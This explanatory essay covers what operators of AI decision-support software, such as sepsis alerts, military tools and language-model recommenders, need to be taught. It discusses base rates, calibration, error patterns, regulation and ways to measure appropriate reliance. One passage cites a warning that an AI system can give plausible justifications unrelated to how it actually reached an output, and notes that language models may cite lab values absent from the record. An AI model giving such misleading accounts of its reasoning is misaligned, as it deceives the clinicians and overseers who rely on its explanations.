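# Training operators of AI decision-support software before deployment or on the job: what to explain about how recommendations are generated

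## AI recommendations, the people who act on them, and when they learn the system

Decision-support software recommends a judgement or action that a person can accept or reject. For example, it may warn nurses that a patient could be getting worse, identify objects for image analysts, or classify aircraft for air defence crews. The operator is the person who decides whether to act on the recommendation. Many newer systems use machine learning, which means that developers fit a statistical model to many past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. The operator usually cannot tell from the screen how the model produced a recommendation. An organisation that introduces such a system has to decide what to teach operators about it, and whether to teach them before they use it on real cases or let them learn on the job.

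### A nurse and a sepsis alert

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the body's organs. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, and the signs are easy to mistake for something else, so hospitals use a lot of software to detect it.

A hypothetical nurse works in an emergency department where software recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record, using vital signs, laboratory results, age, existing illnesses and medication. When a patient's score passes a threshold, an alert appears as she opens the chart, with a short list of the values that raised the score most. She then either tells the physician at once, records that sepsis treatment is already under way, or records that she does not suspect an infection.

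The arrangement closely follows one at two emergency departments in San Diego that used a sepsis prediction model called COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses there chose to notify the physician in about 55% of alerts and closed about 6% without any response. The nurses decided whether to escalate, and the physician still decided on treatment. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a different division of work at Duke University Hospital, where nurses from a separate rapid response team watch the risk list remotely and telephone the emergency physician.

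Following every alert would serve the nurse poorly, and so would ignoring them all. In earlier testing of COMPOSER, at a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, only about 20% of alerts were correct. An older, widely sold model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, missed a larger share of cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports 7,183 emergency visits with an alert, of which 2,253 involved sepsis, and another 3,180 sepsis cases with no alert. Alerts with such high error rates may still be useful. Boussina and colleagues estimated that the sepsis death rate after COMPOSER's launch was 1.9 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, but this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall.

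### What the nurse believes, and how she can go wrong

The nurse's *mental model* of the system is her idea of what the software does, why it does it and where it fails, and it can be wrong. She might think that an alert appears whenever temperature and pulse each cross a fixed limit, as older alerts did, when the model weighs many values together. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) found much the same belief among some of the 20 physicians and nurses they interviewed about TREWS, a sepsis system at a community hospital in the north-eastern United States.

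An *explanation of the system* describes how it produces recommendations in general. An instructor might tell the nurse that developers fitted the model to past patients' records, list the values that go into the score, and point out that none of them describe how a patient looks or sounds. An *explanation of a single recommendation* describes how the system arrived at one output. For example, a patient's alert might list a fast pulse and a high lactate, a blood result that can point to failing circulation. TREWS offered something similar by listing the measurements in the model and starring the most important ones.

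A list of starred values helps explain a single alert, but it does not show the nurse the system's *error pattern*, meaning the kinds of case in which it is wrong more often than usual. One Duke physician recalled that many of the false alarms were flare-ups of chronic lung disease. If that recollection is right, it would be useful for the nurse to know before the next breathless patient arrives, and she could not learn it from any single alert.

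*Automation bias* is following a wrong recommendation, or missing something because the system did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The nurse makes an error of commission if she accepts a sepsis alert for a patient whose history and examination plainly point to lung disease, and an error of omission if she walks past a confused, clammy patient because no alert appeared.

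*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, in which the nurse rejects a correct alert because a machine gave it. Some studies use the term much more loosely, for any rejection of correct advice. But the nurse may have dismissed the alert because the patient looked well, and she might have dismissed a colleague's warning for the same reason. The hospital wants *appropriate reliance* from her, which means following the alert when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure this in several ways.

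### Two routes to knowing the system

*Advance training* is instruction or practice with a system before the operator uses it on real cases. The nurse might spend an hour with an instructor, working through old cases, some where the alert was right and some where it was wrong. *On-the-job learning* is learning by using the system on real cases, with or without organised feedback. The nurse would start working with live alerts and form a view of them over the following months.

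Learning on the job with almost no prior training is easiest to find outside hospitals. Kahn and colleagues describe how drivers learn to use driver-assistance features, which sometimes arrive in a software update with written notes and no test. They cite studies in which drivers who learned only from experience misunderstood or misused the feature after a few encounters. The parallel with decision-support software is loose, because these features steer the car for part of the journey rather than make recommendations, but the way of learning is the same.

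Most organisations train operators both before deployment and on the job, as the published sepsis projects show. Duke trained its rapid response nurses in person on the application and the workflow, while emergency physicians heard about the program by email and at faculty meetings. Both groups learned how well the model performed overall and saw individual cases in which it had detected sepsis hours before the diagnosis. The TREWS team met clinicians before launch to explain how it had developed and validated the alert and what information the alert used. It then kept attending staff meetings and added a button for users' questions about the system's behaviour. The San Diego team spent about six months on preparation, including educational sessions and a silent trial in which physicians reviewed the model's outputs. Once the alerts were live, it gave nurses frequent feedback and further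 education.

Training staff before deployment and giving them feedback afterwards is sensible, but projects that do both are poor evidence on when training works best. Nurses in San Diego responded well to alerts, but nobody could tell how much of this was due to the earlier sessions and how much to the later feedback.

### The case for training in advance

The argument for teaching operators before first use has four premises:

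1. An operator who does not know what a recommendation rests on cannot tell when to follow it.
2. Fast-paced work leaves little chance to find out.
3. Training can convey it beforehand.
4. What training conveys changes what operators do.

The case for training the nurse before deployment depends on the claim about fast-paced work. Without it, the other premises would support teaching her at some point, which could be during her first months with the alerts. Advocates of advance training need only claim that she learns slowly on shift, or that her mistakes harm patients in the meantime. All four premises are open to dispute.

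Epic's newer sepsis model shows why knowing the basis of a recommendation might matter. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using this version as of August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model cannot give accurate predictions in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count has come back. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that first hour and without a blood count. A nurse who knows this will not find a low score at triage very reassuring. *Alert to Action* reports that another hospital system kept its algorithm out of the emergency department because too little data was available at triage for an accurate assessment.

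Interviews by Henry and colleagues cast doubt on whether clinicians need to understand how a system works before they will use it. None of the clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and they did not think that understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions, but they used it and spoke well of it. The interviews recorded clinicians' willingness to use the system but did not test whether they followed the right alerts and dismissed the wrong ones. The study also covered only one hospital, and some of its authors had developed the system.

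Part of the disagreement is over what "rests on" means. One emergency physician in the same study wanted to know which population the developers had derived the tool from, and whether the patients they validated it on resembled the physician's own. This is also knowledge of what a recommendation rests on, though it doesn't include statistics about the model's inner workings. The premise looks much stronger if it requires the nurse to know about inputs, populations and known failures than if it requires the nurse to follow the calculation.

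**Premise 2: learning during the work.** *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee's review of research on people working with AI systems, supports this premise. It reports that operators generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. Henry and colleagues likewise found that competing demands on clinicians' time limited their use of features such as the starred values.

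The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar concern. US law excludes some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA explains how it interprets the conditions for exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, the FDA's position is that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. The FDA did not specify when a decision counts as time critical.

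Operators also have few cases to learn from. COMPOSER produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. If about a fifth were correct, as in the earlier testing, the average nurse saw one correct alert every three months. Nurses may not have learned which alerts were correct, because patients leave the emergency department before their outcomes are known. Several Duke physicians asked for this feedback on cases that they had missed and the software had detected.

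However, the TREWS clinicians said they came to understand the system better by watching how it behaved with different types of patient. At Duke, trust in the program also grew out of experience with it. So people do learn something on the job, but we can't tell from either set of interviews whether they learn the system's error pattern or only get a general sense that its recommendations are usually worth a look.

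The third premise is that training can convey this knowledge beforehand. Duke's experience suggests that a training session may not be enough. Sandhu and colleagues began interviewing 15 nurses and physicians there four months after launch. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to assess whether the model was valid, even though the hospital had trained the nurses extensively. That training had concentrated on the workflow and the application, so the gap may reflect what it covered, and the premise could still hold.

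A harder objection is that the system may change after operators are trained. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that replaced Epic's old sepsis model with a new one and changed nothing else in the workflow. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the visits flagged by the old model involved sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new model, depending on the health system. A nurse who had correctly learned how few of the old model's alerts were real cases would have had an outdated figure after the switch, and a figure from another hospital might have misled her from the start.

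Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. The National Academies note that some want more information on the screen in real time, because operators' mental models become outdated as the system changes. Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, thinks operators under pressure will be too overloaded to use that information. He argues for giving it before or after the moment of use, which he calls displaced transparency.

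**Premise 4: Training changes behaviour.** The nurse might remember everything from the session and still call the physician for every alert, or for none. In its chapter on training, the National Academies committee found a gap in knowledge about how training affects trust between people and AI systems in teams. It also left open whether human team members need training on what an AI system is and what it can do.

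The committee warns that explanations can also lead to over-reliance, citing studies in which an explanation raised people's trust even though it gave them no meaningful new information. People can over-rely on a system even when they know better. Kahn and colleagues recount how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and grew so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He reported this in an email, adding that it was "not a recommended use".

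## What operators need to be told about how a recommendation is generated

Whether training changes what a nurse does depends partly on what the instructor tells her. A few facts about how her hospital's software turns a patient's record into an alert might help her judge an alert about a breathless patient, but an hour on the history of machine learning would not. The instructor can explain most of these facts without mathematics.

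### Inputs, targets and past cases

The nurse needs to know which data the score uses and which it leaves out. The software uses only the electronic record, so information that nobody has entered there cannot affect the score. Suppose a man with an infection took paracetamol at home an hour before he arrived. His temperature is normal, the record shows no dose, and his score stays low. A nurse who has learned about the dose from him, and who knows that the score uses temperature, has good reason not to be reassured by the low score. The National Academies committee's review notes more generally that people understand a system's limits and biases better when they can see which raw data it takes into account.

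Operators need to know what the developers built the software to predict, because it is rarely exactly what the operators want to find out. A nurse, for example, wants to know whether a patient needs a doctor now. The developers needed an outcome they could look up in thousands of old records, such as whether a patient met a written definition of sepsis within the next few hours. A patient with severe internal bleeding needs a doctor at once, but their sepsis score could correctly stay low.

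The choice of target can also affect which errors the model makes. If developers counted a past patient as septic whenever a doctor had ordered antibiotics and blood cultures, the model would partly predict whether doctors suspected sepsis. It would then probably do badly on cases that doctors overlooked, which are the ones where a nurse would most want help.

Other systems base their recommendations on what happened to patients instead of what clinicians decided. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians used one of these, the AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis treatments from patterns in past patients' outcomes. A departure from normal practice is a warning sign in a system built to copy experts, but some departures are to be expected from the AI Clinician because it is meant to find patterns that clinicians have not noticed. The clinicians who found it most useful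 treated its output as one more piece of evidence alongside their own assessment.

Operators also need to know which patients the developers fitted the model to, at which hospitals and in which years. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, David Leslie (2019) of the Alan Turing Institute warns that data samples often fail to represent the people about whom a system draws conclusions. He was writing for public bodies in general, but the problem is easy to find in hospitals. Transplant patients, for example, take drugs that can suppress a fever. If a nurse knows that the developers' records contained few such patients, she knows that the model's overall accuracy figures are a poor guide to its accuracy for them, although it may still perform well.

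### Thresholds and the base-rate sum

The model produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases of sepsis but raises more false alarms. Whoever set it low probably judged that a missed case does far more harm than an unnecessary telephone call. A nurse who knows this can see that frequent false alarms result from that choice and need not mean the software is broken. She should also know that if the screen shows only alerts, a patient just under the threshold looks the same as one with a score near zero.

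Developers usually report two figures about an alert. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition who set it off, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of patients without the condition who set it off. To work out how often an alert is right, the nurse also needs the *base rate*, the share of her patients who have the condition.

Take an alert that catches 90% of true cases and gives false alarms for 5% of everyone else, and use it on 1,000 patients in two different places:

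| | 2% of patients have sepsis | 30% of patients have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 270 |
| Patients without sepsis | 980 | 700 |
| False alarms | 49 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 18 of 67 (27%) | 270 of 305 (89%) |
| Share of patients with no alert who have sepsis | 2 of 933 (0.2%) | 30 of 695 (4%) |

The share of alerts that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false alarm rate and *p* is the base rate.

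The software and its settings are identical in both columns. A nurse who moves from an intensive care unit to a general ward could find that an alert she had learned to act on without hesitation is now wrong almost three times out of four. Where sepsis is common, alerts are reliable, but the absence of one is much less reassuring, as the last row shows.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and the false alarm rate are the same in both places. In practice they also differ, partly because very sick patients without sepsis look more like patients with it. A hospital will give its nurses a better figure by counting its own correct and false alerts than by working one out from the developer's brochure.

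If a check takes two minutes, a 27% chance of sepsis is plenty of reason for the nurse to do one, because sepsis can kill. The same chance might not justify a treatment with serious side effects. The base rate helps her decide how much to do in response to an alert, but not which alerts to doubt, because it is the same for all of them.

### Confidence figures

Some systems attach a number to the recommendation, and "70" could mean several things. It could be a probability, so that about 70% of patients who score 70 turn out to have sepsis. Statisticians call a system *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match the results. The number could also be a rank, meaning that this patient scores higher than 70% of patients. If only 2% of patients have sepsis, a patient at that rank almost certainly doesn't have it. Or the number might only mean that the system places this patient above those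 with lower scores. The nurse can't tell which from the screen, so an instructor has to explain it.

Probabilities that are well calibrated in one setting can be inaccurate in another. If developers fitted the model where sepsis was common and a hospital uses it where sepsis is rare, the stated probabilities will tend to be too high.

The figure may also cover fewer kinds of uncertainty than it seems to. The National Academies committee distinguishes uncertainty about the data, about how a system combines and classifies them, about what will happen next, and about whether a course of action will work. A nurse who reads "70%" doesn't learn whether the oxygen sensor had slipped off the patient's finger, or whether antibiotics would help him.

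Research on displaying confidence has had mixed results. The committee cites a review which found that information about a system's reliability helps people adjust how much they rely on it. It also cites studies where displays of confidence affected how long people took to decide, and others where information about uncertainty did not improve trust. The committee calls for more research on how to present this information.

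### Error patterns and updates

The nurse would most like to know which alerts to doubt. In the earlier ward example, 18 of the 67 alerts were right, or 27%. If 20 of the alerts were for patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease, and only one of those was right, then 17 of the other 47 were right, or 36%. A nurse who knows this error pattern can expect 5% of alerts to be right for patients with these flare-ups and 36% for everyone else, instead of 27% for all patients. She may still check on a breathless patient with lung disease, but she has a reason to look for another cause.

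Before anyone can teach the software's error pattern, someone has to measure it by sorting past alerts by kind of patient and counting the mistakes in each group. Counts from small groups are unreliable. If a hospital has seen 12 alerts for transplant patients and 10 were false, the true rate of false alerts might be much lower or higher. An instructor who presents staff anecdotes as an error pattern could easily teach nurses to dismiss correct alerts. Experimenters have tried teaching people measured error patterns directly, which avoids this problem.

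An update can change any of these facts. A new version may use different inputs or be wrong about different patients, and a hospital can change the threshold without changing the model. For example, nurses used to Epic's old sepsis model would have been too pessimistic about alerts from its replacement. Operators need to be told when an update happens and which of the facts they learned no longer hold, and they may need retraining after a large change.

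Physicians have also asked to be told whom to contact when the software seems to be wrong. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), they wanted a tool's outputs to come with information on how to give feedback and get help with its performance. One wanted any audit of a questioned recommendation to go to someone who knew the medical literature better than the physician who had questioned it. The physicians also worried about how a court would treat the tool's recommendation in a malpractice case. A nurse might well have the same worry, which would give her a reason to follow alerts whether or not they are right.

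### When a language model writes the recommendation

A language model is software that developers train on very large amounts of text, and it writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hospital might use one to read a patient's notes and write a recommendation such as "possible sepsis, suggest lactate and blood cultures", followed by reasons. The nurse needs the same kinds of facts as before, but several of them are different for a language model.

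A language model's inputs are harder to list than those of a conventional sepsis model, which uses a fixed set of values. The language model works from whatever text the hospital's software passes to it, which may vary between patients and omit part of a long record. It can also reproduce general medical claims from its training text that are unrelated to the patient. The wording of the request can affect the answer, and the same request may produce different answers because the software usually chooses words partly at random.

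Developers generally fit a language model to text and then adjust it to give answers that people find helpful or correct. The model has no known sensitivity or false alarm rate for sepsis unless someone has tested it on sepsis cases, and there may be no threshold to explain. When it writes "very likely", it generates that phrase in the same way as the rest of the text. The phrase might match how often such statements are right, but someone has to count past cases to find out.

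The software can make mistakes that a conventional risk score doesn't, such as citing a laboratory value that appears nowhere in the record. Because the sentence around such a value reads normally, nurses need to learn to check cited facts against the chart, especially those the recommendation depends on.

Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, warn in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that an AI system can produce a justification that people find plausible but that bears little resemblance to the computation behind the output. They were writing about advanced systems for military commanders, but the warning applies equally well to a language model in a hospital. Such text might persuade people because, according to the National Academies committee, an explanation in the terms and format of the reader's profession gains credibility from its style, regardless of its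 content. Language models write fluent clinical prose without any special effort by the developer.

The nurse can still use the stated reasons, but she should treat them as claims about the patient, not as a description of how the software works. If the text reads "lactate has doubled since this morning", she can look it up, and if it is true, it matters however the software arrived at its recommendation.

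### What clinicians have asked to know

The list so far comes from thinking about what a nurse could use. *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions for diagnosing prostate cancer. Besides the reasoning behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to be told up front about the system's known strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view", and what its designers had optimised it to do.

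The pathologists spoke of the software's point of view because they were comparing it to a colleague who gives a second opinion. Pathologists grade prostate tumours by how abnormal the tissue looks, and competent ones disagree. Someone who knows that a colleague tends to grade severely can allow for it. A model trained on that colleague's grades will tend to grade severely too, and its users could make the same allowance if somebody told them about it. It also helps users to know what the tool was tuned to prioritise, since one tuned to miss as few cancers as possible will flag more harmless tissue.

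In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) asked 12 health professionals and four students similar questions, using introductory materials for a system that assesses stroke patients' rehabilitation exercises. Besides the usual accuracy figures, participants wanted benchmarks to compare them with, information about the system's practical benefits, and a chance to try it.

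Both studies support teaching facts about the system as a whole, and they fit what the emergency physician in the TREWS interviews wanted to know about the tool's original patients. They are weaker evidence about what helps people make decisions, because interviews record what people want. The pathologists might have read a page on strengths and limitations with interest and then graded as before. People may also fail to ask for useful information because they don't know about it; for example, a clinician who has never seen the base-rate calculation is unlikely to request it.

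### Knowing how a system works and knowing where it errs

Premise 1 is too strong if taken literally, because an operator can sometimes tell when to follow a recommendation without knowing what it is based on. Nurses, for example, use laboratory tests every day without knowing the chemistry. But they know that a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high potassium reading, and that is enough to prompt them to repeat the test when the result doesn't fit the patient, even if they can't explain why the error happens.

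Operators probably need to be told something about how the system works as well as its error pattern, because an error pattern covers only the kinds of case that someone has counted. Knowing the system's inputs lets operators anticipate errors that nobody has listed. For example, nobody is likely to have a table of errors for patients who took paracetamol at home, which can lower a fever. A nurse can work out that such a patient's low score is suspect only if she knows that the score uses temperature and that the home dose is missing from the record.

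This sort of reasoning can also mislead. The nurse might expect the software to fail for patients on drugs that slow the heart, because a slow pulse could hide an infection. But the model uses medication as an input and may already adjust for it correctly. Her expectation is sensible, but only a count of the model's actual errors could show whether it is true. So a measured error pattern should take priority where one exists, and knowledge of the inputs should cover the rest.

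Operators seem to gain little from knowing the calculation itself. A nurse who knew the formula that combines 40 values into a score would have no time to apply it, and she couldn't use it to detect a slipped sensor. She also doesn't need it to compare an alert with what she sees in the patient.

There is some evidence that operators benefit from seeing the reasons for individual recommendations. The National Academies committee describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) that varied how much a software agent's display showed to its users. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its recommendations by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by 14%. Users saw this information on a screen while making the decision, so the experiment doesn't show that a prior lesson would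 have the same effect.

A weaker version of premise 1 therefore looks right. An operator who knows neither the inputs nor the error pattern can still compare a recommendation with her own assessment, but when they disagree, she has only the system's overall record to help her decide between them. Training can improve on that only if the errors follow a pattern she can recognise at the time. If nothing she can see predicts which alerts are false, training won't help her identify them, and the hospital would do better to improve the model or make alerts easier to check.

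### Could operators do without explanations?

The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), argues that explainability mainly serves the people who design and troubleshoot a system and matters far less to those who use it. A developer who discovers that a model recognises tanks by the muddy ground around them can collect new images and retrain it, but a soldier who sees the same thing on a screen can't fix the model. Wood also fears that calling a system explainable could make people think mistakes are less likely when they use it.

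Wood makes a good case against teaching operators the software's inner workings, but much of the list above still applies. A soldier who knows that the developers trained the model only on images of muddy ground has a reason to be careful in a desert. Someone who knows how the developers built the model can tell him this in one sentence of a briefing, without a display of the model's reasoning. If designers are the main audience for explanations, they are also the people who can discover such facts and pass them on to operators.

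Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to recommend strategies that are effective because people wouldn't have thought of them, and they argue that the more creative a recommendation is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. Their examples come from games, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which Go masters first took for a mistake but which turned out to be pivotal. A commander who insists on understanding such a recommendation might reject it and lose to an enemy who follows similar recommendations without needing to understand them.

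They also don't think that training people to be better sceptics would solve the problem, because scepticism takes time. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders given AI recommendations slowed down as they questioned the system's logic.

Hill and Blair propose cross-checking recommendations instead of explaining them. Artillery crews fire only when independently calculated solutions agree within a tolerance. Similarly, several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if the systems agreed. Disagreement would alert people to hidden biases or faulty data and prompt them to investigate.

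Agreement between two systems is reassuring only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 1%. If they share training data or assumptions, they might be wrong in the same cases, and joint errors could approach 10%. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, but someone would have to measure how much this reduces shared errors. The commander would need to know the result before treating agreement as reassurance.

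Their scheme also leaves people with the hardest cases. When the systems disagree, someone has to work out why, probably in a hurry, and it is hard to see how they could without knowing what data each system uses and where it tends to fail. Operators might need this knowledge less often because of cross-checking, but it matters more when they do need it.

The examples from games are also a doubtful guide to war. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so developers could test AlphaGo over many games before anyone had to trust Move 37. Commanders have no comparable record for an untried strategy in a real campaign. The sepsis nurse's situation differs from both, because her software doesn't propose brilliant plans that nobody can understand, and she can examine the patient herself.

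Still, Hill and Blair are right that some recommendations will come too fast for anyone to examine the reasons. The best guide then is how the system has performed in similar conditions, and they end by calling for confidence built on experience. A record of successes and failures sorted by conditions shows the system's error pattern, so their argument supports teaching operators that pattern.

Leslie accepts that opacity may be tolerable in certain applications, but considers it deeply problematic where the data could carry traces of discrimination. This is a reason to keep explanations for those uses even if operators could manage without them. A benefits office's model, for example, might have an excellent record overall but treat one group unfairly. Somebody has to be able to find that out, though it could be an auditor with time to investigate rather than the caseworker.

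### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier systems, has several articles on what operators should know. Article 4 covers AI systems in general. It used to require providers (who develop or sell a system) and deployers (the organisations that use it) to do their best to ensure their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

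An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI weakened the AI literacy duty in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission had originally proposed removing the duty from organisations. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the duty was softened because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

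Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must give the deployer instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups and information about the input and training data. This is close to the list for the sepsis alert, but the instructions go to the hospital, and Article 13 does not require anyone to teach them to the nurse.

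Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

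The omnibus also postponed these duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. A sepsis alert that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

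The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detailed advice on the training itself. *Task 5*, its guidance on preparing staff to use an AI system, calls operators "implementers" and recommends teaching them the basics of machine learning, the system's strengths and limitations, and how to read signs of uncertainty such as error bars. The ICO also advises covering both over-reliance and distrust of correct results. It notes that people may go along with a system because they fear being held accountable for disagreeing with it, like the physicians who worried about malpractice.

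The ICO wants operators to understand the correlations that link the input data to the result, and to work out which of these matter for the person concerned. This is more than premise 1 requires, and it is partly so that operators can justify a decision to the person it affects. A caseworker might know when a model is reliable and still be unable to tell an applicant why she was refused. Organisations that must explain their decisions to the people affected will therefore need to teach operators more than those that only want accurate decisions.

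The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. For those, many states have endorsed the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, states should train personnel who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

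Set against the sepsis list, the three texts compare as follows:

| Content | AI Act, Article 13 (information for the deployer) | ICO guidance (training for staff) | Political Declaration (training for personnel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Where appropriate | Yes, with their links to the result | Not named |
| Prediction target | Intended purpose | Not named | Not named |
| Past cases behind the model | Where appropriate | In general terms | Not named |
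| Threshold and base rate | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Confidence figures | Information for interpreting output, where applicable | Confidence intervals and error bars | Not named |
| Error pattern | Known circumstances that affect accuracy; some groups | Strengths and limitations | Capabilities and limitations |
| Updates | Changes planned in advance; software updates | Not named | Not named |

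The term "limitations" in these texts is so broad that an instructor could cover it with either a slide that reads "the system can make mistakes" or a list, based on measurements, of the patients for whom most alerts are false. Only the list would help the nurse judge a particular alert.

None of the texts requires a test of understanding, a number of training hours, or practice on cases where the system was wrong, and none sets a deadline for telling operators about an update. Article 26 requires "necessary" competence without providing a way to measure it, and the new Article 4 expressly does not guarantee a particular level. A hospital could check whether its nurses understood the software before they used it on patients by showing them 20 old cases and asking which ones it would have flagged and which of those alerts they would doubt. The hospital would have to decide for itself what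 counted as a pass.

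## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

A hospital that wants to set a pass mark for training has to decide what to measure. Nurses' ratings of how much they trust the software are a weak guide to what they do when an alert appears, although a questionnaire after the training session is the easiest measure to collect.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, the 2004 review by Lee and See that introduced the idea of designing for appropriate reliance, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, and time, workload and self-confidence affect whether trust leads to it. A nurse may trust the software and still ignore an alert because another patient has just collapsed. Her colleague may have little trust in the software but still call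 the physician after an alert because hospital policy requires it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared attitude and behaviour in the same people. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

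Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", because people can trust automation too much or too little. Pilots have failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators have rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

The review also distinguishes several ways in which trust can match a system's abilities. Trust is well calibrated when its level fits how capable the system is. It is specific when it changes with the function or the situation, as when a nurse trusts an alert less for a patient with chronic lung disease. Her trust could be right on average even if she trusted every alert equally. Telling her that the software often makes mistakes would only change her overall level of trust.

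### Four outcomes and two ratios

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know what the operator would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked people to decide, look at the system's recommendation, and decide again. The measure counts only cases where the first decision differs from the recommendation. If a nurse and the software both suspect sepsis, her final answer is the same whether she relied on the software or ignored it.

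When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and the operator either switches to the system's answer or refuses to. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Operator first wrong, system right | Operator first right, system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator switches | Correct switch | Wrong switch |
| Operator refuses | Wrong refusal | Correct refusal |

Schemmer and colleagues use these to calculate two ratios:

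- *Relative AI reliance* is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases in which the operator was wrong and the system right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the number of correct refusals divided by the number of cases in which the operator was right and the system wrong.

Both ratios equal 1 for an operator who always ends up with the right answer. An operator who follows every recommendation scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who rejects them all scores the reverse, so neither ratio is very informative alone.

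### Scepticism and discernment

Suppose a hospital tests three nurses on old records with known outcomes. Each nurse first judges whether a patient has sepsis and then learns whether the software raised an alert. All three see no sign of sepsis in the same 50 patients, but the software raised an alert for all 50. Thirty of those alerts were correct and 20 were false. The first nurse has had no training, the second has heard a general warning that the software is often wrong, and the third has learned when it tends to be wrong.

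| | No training | General warning | Error pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct switches, out of 30 | 24 (80%) | 15 (50%) | 25 (83%) |
| Correct refusals, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) | 15 (75%) |
| Right answers, out of 50 | 32 | 29 | 40 |
| False alerts followed, out of 20 | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) | 5 (25%) |

The warning led the second nurse to refuse more false alerts than the untrained nurse (14 compared with 8), but also more correct ones (15 compared with 6). Overall, she gets fewer answers right than the untrained nurse, and fewer than the 30 she would have got right by following every alert.

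*Scepticism* is how readily an operator refuses recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. *Discernment* is how much more often the operator follows right recommendations than wrong ones. The untrained nurse follows 80% of correct alerts and 60% of false ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The warned nurse follows 50% and 30%, also a gap of 20 points, so she is more sceptical than the untrained nurse but no more discerning. The nurse who learned the error pattern has a gap of 58 points.

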